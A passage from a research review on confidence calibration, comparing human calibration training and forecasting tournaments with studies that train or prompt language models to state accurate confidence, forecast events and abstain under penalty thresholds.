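Feedback reduced overconfidence and the lecture improved discrimination, but neither type of training did both. Each benefit was statistically significant only on the hard slides when the trained students were compared with students who had no training. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that require separate training.

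Confidence also shifted by similar amounts on easy and hard slides. Students who received feedback became about 6 points less confident on the hard slides and 4 points less on the easy ones, mostly because they stopped saying 0% and 100%. The lecture raised confidence by about 15 points on the hard slides and 14 on the easy ones. Accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides but only 7 on the easy ones, so the lecture made students more overconfident on the easy slides.

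In Oskamp's 1962 experiment with hospital patients' profiles, students who learned classification rules became more accurate without becoming more confident. Those students had also found out which of their answers were wrong. Stone and Opel's lecture presented each period's characteristics as fairly firm rules, and the students who heard it may have expected those rules to give the answer in most cases.

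### Teaching a model from its own repeated answers

Steyvers and colleagues' fine-tuning method resembles calibration feedback. It sets the target confidence for each question according to how much the model's ten answers agree. The example answers are the model's own, right or wrong, so they don't teach it the subject.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on three sets of questions: MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and TriviaQA (trivia). They tested the models on new questions from those sets and on three sets not used in training, which cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results before and after training on all three training sets together.

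| Test questions | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar sets** | | | |
| MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 21% → 20% | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 49% → 48% | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| **Unfamiliar sets** | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
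| LegalBench | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K alone, its calibration error on that set fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The fall in calibration error is less impressive than it looks, because a constant confidence of 21% would have eliminated almost all of the error. The researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, leaving a hard set that the model mostly got wrong with confidence near 100%. The higher AUROC is better evidence, and it did not come from better answers, since accuracy on the familiar sets did not change significantly overall.

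On the unfamiliar sets, calibration error fell by only 0.03 on average and AUROC rose by 0.05. On the familiar sets, with a separate model trained for each, the improvements were 0.57 and 0.17. Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, which was much easier for the model than its training questions. Llama's calibration error on TruthfulQA also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18, although it fell below 0.10 on medicine and law. Both models had trained on questions they often got wrong, so they were probably underconfident on easier ones, as the human trainees might have been, but calibration error alone does not show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident.

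Training on a single subject could also make answers less accurate. After training only on trivia, GPT-4.1-mini got 6% of the arithmetic problems right, down from 21%.

### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also gave the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Someone who can rate their confidence in each of two answers should be able to say which rating is higher. But training the models to rate single answers did not reliably improve their comparisons, and training them to compare questions did not improve their ratings. Steyvers and colleagues infer that the models learned two separate routines instead of drawing on one sense of certainty.

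The tasks also differ in timing, which may matter. A model comparing two questions chooses between them before it writes either answer, whereas a model rating its confidence has already written its answer. Training on both tasks together raised AUROC for ratings on the unfamiliar sets by a further 0.03 in each model. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons but made Llama's worse.

A change in how confidence is worded seems to be less of an obstacle. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tuned three models to state percentages on HotpotQA questions. The training penalized the squared error of each percentage the model might state, weighted by the probability that the model would state it. When asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead, the fine-tuned models still had better discrimination than the original models. The improvement in calibration carried over unevenly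 to new subjects. Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning.

### Good calibration that depends on the test

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, using several calibration rewards, some of which are simplified versions of other researchers' methods. It then tested the models on difficult science questions (GPQA), trivia, and short factual questions that the models nearly always got wrong (SimpleQA). The table shows calibration error, then AUROC, for the larger model (30 billion parameters).

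| Reward | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.16 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.51 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.03 / 0.81 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.14 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.67 |
| Confidence before reasoning | 0.02 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Confidence after answering, matched to the share of attempts that succeed | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.73 | 0.18 / 0.87 | 0.49 / 0.68 |
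| CALIBER | 0.02 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.73 | 0.11 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.67 |

The model that stated its confidence only before reasoning had almost perfect calibration on mathematics but almost no discrimination. On the other sets, it got 61% of the GPQA questions, 62% of the trivia questions and 5% of the SimpleQA questions right, and in each case its accuracy plus its calibration error is about 80%. The model was apparently stating about 80% confidence whatever the subject, so it was well calibrated on mathematics because it got 83% of those problems right.

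CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice. The number it gives before reasoning should match how often its attempts at the question succeed, and the number it gives after answering should match whether that answer is right. The table uses the second number. On GPQA and trivia, this method gave the lowest calibration error in both models, though other rewards sometimes separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. Matching each number to its target mattered more on new subjects. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, the smaller model was about as well calibrated on mathematics as before, but both models had higher calibration error on all three new sets.

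A large fall in calibration error on a new subject can come entirely from lower confidence. On GPQA, CALIBER reduced the smaller model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.09, but the model's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.59. The model was right 38% of the time, so always stating 38% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.236, slightly better than the 0.246 it achieved.

The smaller model partly adjusted to difficulty. Its accuracy was 78% on mathematics and 5% on SimpleQA. If all of its calibration error on SimpleQA was overconfidence, its average confidence fell from roughly 78% to 35%, a sensitivity to difficulty of about 0.6, which is close to that of the people who had read the calibration research. The comparison is loose, because a switch from mathematics to obscure facts is much easier to notice than one from easy to hard trivia questions.

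### Self-knowledge or a better report

The idea that models have more information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence conveys is several years old. Steyvers and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) as evidence that models have internal signals of uncertainty. Such a signal can be estimated from outside the model by checking how often its repeated answers to a question agree. The table shows how well this agreement separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, and how well stated confidence did so before and after training on each set of questions.

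| Model and questions | Agreement among ten answers | Stated confidence before | Stated confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU-Pro | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

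Before training, agreement was a better guide than stated confidence in every case. Training narrowed the gap, and in one case stated confidence became the better guide. This suggests that the models mostly learned to report a signal that was already there. But AUROC changed, which rescaling their old numbers could not have done, so they must have based their reports on different information.

That may be why this training improved discrimination in models while calibration feedback did not improve it in people. Before training, the models' confidence clustered around values such as 85%, 90% and 95%, and on some sets it was almost unrelated to whether they were right. The students' confidence in their judgments of the slides contained some information about the right answer even before feedback. If it already reflected most of what they could sense, feedback could correct their overall level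 of confidence, but there was little unused information left for them to draw on.

The models may also have learned which kinds of question they usually get wrong. A model could then lower its confidence on long arithmetic problems, for example, without detecting anything about its own answer. That knowledge would be of little use on questions about law, which would help explain the smaller gains on unfamiliar subjects. But there was also less to gain on medicine and common misconceptions, where stated confidence was already fairly informative before training. Training a second model to predict the first model's errors from the questions alone could help separate these explanations. If its predictions were as accurate on new subjects as the first model's confidence, that confidence would reflect knowledge of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

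## Forecasting: scored forecasters and models trained on how events turned out

Enough knowledge can justify 100% confidence in the answer to a quiz question, but not in most forecasts. In September 2011 the organizers of a forecasting tournament asked how likely government forces were to be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes happen in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that trained forecasters working in teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

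Their low estimates may still have been right. If half of a forecaster's questions are about events with a 90% chance of happening and half are about events with a 10% chance, always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, while stating the exact probabilities gives an expected score of 0.09. No reward can bring the expected score below that, because the minimum for each question is p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. Studying for a quiz lowers this minimum by moving p toward 0 or 1, but studying for a forecast does so only until the forecaster has used all the available evidence.

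### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service started issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. These forecasters earned a salary, not a payment for each accurate forecast.

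Mellers and colleagues mention that racetrack bettors are also well calibrated, as are expert bridge players when they predict whether they will make their contract. Like salaried forecasters, both groups get clear feedback repeatedly. Salaried forecasters, unlike bettors, have no money on the result, so payment for accuracy doesn't seem necessary. But the comparison can't show that feedback is enough by itself, because people in all three groups also know their subject well, and those who predict badly may give up.

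### A tournament with flat pay

The 2011 question came from a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community. Mellers and colleagues ran one of the five competing university teams and built randomized experiments into it. Over two years, their volunteers forecast 199 geopolitical outcomes. The volunteers' goal was the lowest possible Brier score, but their pay didn't depend on it. Everyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second. Leaderboards showed the best scores.

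Some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to check how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked in teams that shared news and criticized each other's reasoning. After the first year, the researchers called the top 2% (60 people) superforecasters and put them into five elite teams. The table gives second-year Brier scores on the original scale from 0 to 2, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

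| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

People chose which questions to answer, so these averages are only a rough comparison. Training and teamwork also helped when the researchers standardized scores within each question.

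The course improved calibration and discrimination in both years. In Stone and Opel's experiment with art slides, feedback had improved only calibration, and a lecture had improved only discrimination. One possible reason is that the tournament course taught a way to arrive at a number. Someone who starts from how often similar events happen will avoid extreme forecasts and give different forecasts for different kinds of event.

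The effect of grouping the best forecasters is harder to judge because all the top performers joined elite teams, leaving no equally good forecasters working alone for comparison. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their title and teammates may have motivated them, or they may already have been unusually keen.

Most of the forecasters were fairly well calibrated but somewhat overconfident, especially when they said 100%. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made soon after a question opened, and about 90% of the time when made near its close. Mellers and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to forecasters failing to update their forecasts.

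The tournament shows that forecasts can improve a lot without payment for accuracy. It can't show whether such a payment would have helped further, because everyone was paid the same flat rate. It also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, since everyone could see their own scores.

### Real money and play money

Prediction markets offer a more direct comparison. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 65 cents implies a probability of about 65%. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two of these markets on 208 American football games. Traders on TradeSports bet their own money, while those on NewsFutures used play money, which the richest players could spend on a few real prizes each month.

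The two sites were equally accurate, each with a Brier score of about 0.219. When the researchers entered the prices in a contest against 1,947 people, the play-money site was 11th after 14 weeks and the real-money site 12th. (The lead author was a cofounder of NewsFutures.)

This is weak evidence about how money affects any one person. Traders chose their own site, and a market price reflects the whole group, including how much weight each trader carries. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information. But it also gives more weight to rich traders, however they got their money, while traders on a play-money site can get rich only by predicting well.

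Information about football is also plentiful and free, and large betting markets already existed. Money might matter more where information is harder to find. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on events outside sports.

### Training a model on events that have already happened

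A language model can practice on past events, as long as they happened after its training text was collected. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and picked a random date for each from the period when its market was open. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model the question and news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was minus the squared error. In a second round of training, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

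The reward had no separate term for correctness. In a quiz, this would have taught the model to give wrong answers with zero confidence. A forecaster cannot do this, because it cannot change whether the event happens.

The test used 1,265 later questions. ReMax and modified GRPO are two training algorithms, and the ReMax result combines seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
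|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Better calibration probably explains only a small part of the 0.025 improvement in Brier score. If the gap between confidence and frequency were the same at every level of confidence, miscalibration would add 0.089², or 0.008, to the original model's score and 0.004 to the ReMax model's. Uneven gaps would make both figures larger, but probably not by enough to explain the full improvement. The rest must come from better discrimination or from fewer unusable outputs, which counted as 0.25. By the same reasoning, most of the market's lead over the models comes from better discrimination.

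The models' forecasts still contained some information that the market prices did not. In a simulation that placed one small bet on every question, the ReMax model made $52 on $433 of bets, and o1 made $39. The ReMax model's profit came almost entirely from questions priced between 40% and 60%. Its bets on those questions won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

### How dividing by the spread teaches overconfidence

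Turtel and colleagues modified GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, because the standard version made their model far too confident. With that version and no other safeguards, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. After the modification, 8% were that extreme.

In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and the standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues removed this division.

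Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, explain why it does harm when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the model's forecasts are 70% and half are 90%. The reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 for the 70% forecasts and −0.01 for the 90% forecasts, with an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, respectively, with an average of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The table shows how strongly training reinforces the 90% forecasts.

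| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The figures for the 70% forecasts are the same with the signs reversed. Without the division, the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, and training favors the honest forecast. The division makes every gain and loss the same size, so training favors whichever forecast is closer more often, by however little. Once the model forecasts 90%, training favors 99% over 90% for the same reason.

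Bereket and Leskovec calculate that the distortion almost disappears when a group's forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, and grows as they gather on one side of 50%. Overconfidence therefore increases the distortion, which in turn makes the forecasts more overconfident.

They first tested this on a toy model that learned the chance of a "yes" for 20 kinds of question. Trained with standard GRPO, the model ended up stating the lowest possible probability for every kind with a chance below 50%, and the highest possible for every kind above 50%. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular trait of a cell, using real laboratory results.

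| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Right when rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Toy model, no division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiments, standard GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments, no division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Checking only the share of right answers would not have revealed the problem. The gene result for standard GRPO comes from late in training, after its score on held-out data had started to fall, so stopping earlier would have done less damage. Bereket and Leskovec's remedy is to leave out the division by the spread. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms without that division, also gave good calibration. The reward in these experiments was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. A proper rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest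 forecasts if the training algorithm rescales the rewards afterward.

### Stronger models in 2026

By 2026, researchers were training larger models without the division. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which Thinking Machines published in March, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b this way on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Training raised the model's score by 7 points when it had research reports and forecasting tools, but by only 3 without them.

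Mantic's model worked from reports prepared in advance, whereas *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a smaller model search for itself during training, so that the reward could also shape how it looked for evidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Its Brier score of 0.254 was marginally better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either. The researchers had left out questions on which the market was nearly certain, and they hid the market prices from the models. Those prices scored 0.189, so there was useful information about these events that the models had not found.

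A model can forecast badly because it lacks evidence or because it misjudges the evidence it has. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *AlphaBet*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. On questions with several possible outcomes, its Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 2) improved from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then gave the articles found by the original model and by the trained model to several models that could not search. Using the trained model's articles instead of the original's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both models had the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, and with no articles it was ahead by 0.035. Most of the gain therefore came from turning information into probabilities, a step that includes reasoning as well as honest reporting.

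Ye and colleagues also compared training with and without GRPO's division. The division made Brier scores worse, mainly by worsening calibration, but had no significant effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

The best AI forecasters are now close to the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This progress is not evidence that rewarding calibration works, because many successful systems have combined general-purpose models with good research. Mantic, for example, beat most professionals in a fall 2025 tournament before it had fine-tuned any model.

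### Repetition, feedback and the limit of the score

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If someone says 70% when the true chance is 60%, it takes about 100 such forecasts for the gap to be twice its standard error. A weather forecaster can collect that many in about a year. The tournament volunteers answered an average of 65 questions in the second year, spread over all levels of confidence, and waited months for many of the results. They could hardly have calibrated themselves from their own scores alone, which may be why a short course on forming estimates was so useful.

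Training on events that have already resolved avoids the wait for outcomes, and one run can include thousands of them. Using several forecast dates per event also helps. Ye and colleagues' trained model had a Brier score of 0.626 with several dates per event and 0.668 with one (lower is better). But the supply of events is limited. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because on a second pass it learned the outcomes themselves. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day and assigns the reward when each event resolves.

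Clear outcomes matter because a program has to compute the reward, though none of these experiments varied how clear the outcomes were. Even a clear outcome can reward poor reasoning, because when an unlikely event happens, the attempt that gave it the highest probability gets the highest reward. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to rationalize them. Such errors should average out over many events, provided that the algorithm doesn't shrink large losses.

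A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made the best use of the evidence would still have an expected score equal to the average of p(1 − p). Nobody knows how large this minimum is for real events, but market prices give a rough upper limit. On Turtel and colleagues' questions, it can hardly be much more than the market's score of 0.151, so the best model, at 0.190, could still improve. The minimum also shrinks as an event approaches. The superforecasters' score fell from 0.25 in the first week of a question to 0.07 in the last, as more news came in.

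In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all stopped improving at about the same score. This does not necessarily mean that training failed. The reward used a logarithmic rule to compare their forecasts with market prices. Even a model that copied every price would fall short of a perfect score under this rule, because the prices reflect uncertainty. The models may have reached that limit, or they may have got all they could from the short news summaries they all received.

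## Telling a model the stakes, and giving it more time to reason

A training reward changes a model's parameters over thousands of answers. A payment to a person works faster because it raises the stakes of a single judgment without changing what the person knows. For a model that has already been trained, the closest equivalents are stating the stakes in the prompt (the text that comes with the question) and letting the model write more reasoning before it answers.

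### Tips and threats

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) mentions a social media post claiming that models respond better when the user offers a tip. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested eight additions to a prompt, including tips of a thousand and a trillion dollars, a threat to punch the model and a threat to shut it down. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered 198 science questions from GPQA and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, with each question asked 25 times with each addition and 25 times without any.

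Each test included 40 comparisons with the plain prompt. Five were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, while chance would produce about two on each test. But most effects were small. The one notable improvement, of almost 10 percentage points, came when Gemini 2.0 Flash was told it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and could earn $1 billion. The shutdown threat, written as an email, made both Gemini models perform worse because they sometimes responded to the email instead of the question.

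Accuracy on some questions changed by as much as 36 percentage points, which Meincke and colleagues take as a sign that the effects are real but unpredictable. But with 25 attempts per prompt, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 14 points on a question the model gets right half the time. Among thousands of such comparisons, chance would produce some swings of 36 points.

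The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a tip changes a model's confidence. The prompts also didn't include an option to decline to answer, which would have let the model avoid the consequences of an error.

### A rule for when to answer

Most tests of language models give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a different rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the prompt also states. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

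p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 50. If it answers all of them, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong on average and scores −60. If it answers only the first 50, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong on average and scores +30.

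This rule is closely related to the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training. Multiplying every score by 1 − t doesn't change when answering pays, and it makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Now suppose a model states confidence q and answers whenever q is above the threshold. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

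∫₀^q (c − t) dt = cq − q²/2.

Doubling this gives 2cq − q², which equals c − (q − c)², the reward used by Damani and colleagues. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result. Training with that reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once, as long as something compares its stated confidence with the threshold afterward.

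### Whether models abstain more when errors cost more

In 2025, stating a penalty for wrong answers had little effect on models. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer on school arithmetic, medical questions and GPQA. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets one answer in ten wrong loses an average of about nine points per question.

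Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also asked models for their confidence, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The models' confidence and abstention rates barely changed. The researchers then made the decision for the models, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence was above the threshold where answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which is 91% at a penalty of 10. The table shows results for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. Scores are scaled by the penalty, and a model that always abstains gets 0.

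| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its own confidence | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their uncertainty and failed to act on it. The models' decisions clearly didn't match their confidence, but the gain from the rule is weaker evidence than it looks. Every score in the last column is still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The rule may have helped mainly by making the models answer fewer questions, regardless of which ones they dropped.

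Some models respond to stated payoffs. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini questions about mostly obscure facts. They asked for its confidence, gave it some principles about truthfulness, and told it that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. It answered 56% of the questions, compared with 76% when they left out the payoffs, and it abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong.

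Under these payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence, yet 64% of the answers the model gave were right. It scored about 0.34 on average, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining. Zong and colleagues also found that the reward for abstaining had far more influence than the penalty for errors. That may be why the same model responded to the payoffs here but not in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where abstaining earned nothing, though the questions and instructions also differed. In the political quizzes, people chose "don't know" for a small certain payment nearly half the time.

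Kalai and colleagues' later version, published in *Nature* in 2026, rescales the original rule to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarizes Kalai and colleagues' results for four leading models. All four abstained more as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9 they still scored below a model that always abstains.

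### The option or the number

A model that abstains more when given such a rule may be reacting to the mention of abstaining and not to the threshold. Moon separated these effects in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that added instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

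A flat abstention rate near 90% could still fit the rule if a model believed almost all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. But without the extra line, the models abstained 5.5 points less at the higher threshold, which can't happen if they follow the rule and the threshold doesn't alter their beliefs. Moon also showed them one of their own answers, told them its probability of being right, and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on real questions hardly changed with the threshold either.

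Larger models may use their confidence to decide when to abstain without correctly applying the threshold they are given. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence predicted when it would abstain about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other predictors did. But Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at 10%, even though a blind guess among the four options has a 25% chance of being right.

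### Training a model to follow the threshold

Training can make a model more cautious, which prompts mostly don't. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, each with a different penalty for errors. The copy trained with no penalty got 11.4% of the problems wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%. If both were scored with a penalty of 10, the first would lose about 0.25 points per problem and the second would gain about 0.35. A single model trained with varying penalties in the prompt responded only weakly to them.

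Wu and colleagues first tried the same thing with Qwen3-4B, drawing a random threshold for each training question and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more overall, even at a threshold of zero, but its abstention rate was about the same at every threshold. They attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which makes forecasters overconfident and also erases the size of the penalty. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, four wrong and four abstaining. A wrong answer earns −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. After GRPO rescales the rewards, wrong answers count as −1 and abstentions as +1 in both cases. The rescaled rewards partly reflect the threshold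 only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually shrank the rewards at high thresholds during training, because a penalty that grows without limit would otherwise dominate. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model stopped responding to the threshold, which is good evidence for their explanation.

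Whether the model met the threshold depended on the task. The next table shows results for their larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. The shortfall is how far the accuracy of its answers fell below the stated threshold, counted as zero when it met the threshold and averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The third column shows what the shortfall would have been if its answers had stayed as accurate as when it had to answer every question.

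| Test | Right when it must answer | Shortfall if accuracy never rose (points) | Actual shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard mathematics) | 27% | 23 | 0 |
| GPQA (science) | 47% | 11 | 7 |
| HotpotQA (paragraphs supplied) | 67% | 4 | 1 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge) | 20% | 28 | 21 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8% | 38 | 37 |

On the mathematics problems, the model abstained on enough of the questions it would have gotten wrong to meet every threshold. On obscure facts, it also abstained more than a model trained only for correctness, but the answers it still gave were hardly more likely to be right. He et al. suggest that errors on such questions reflect missing knowledge, so the model has little basis for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model had also trained on mathematics and HotpotQA but not on pure recall, which could explain part of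 the difference.

### A small model and GPT-5

After their first attempt failed, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterward. They report that this model gained far more from abstaining than GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, one version's gain was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5.

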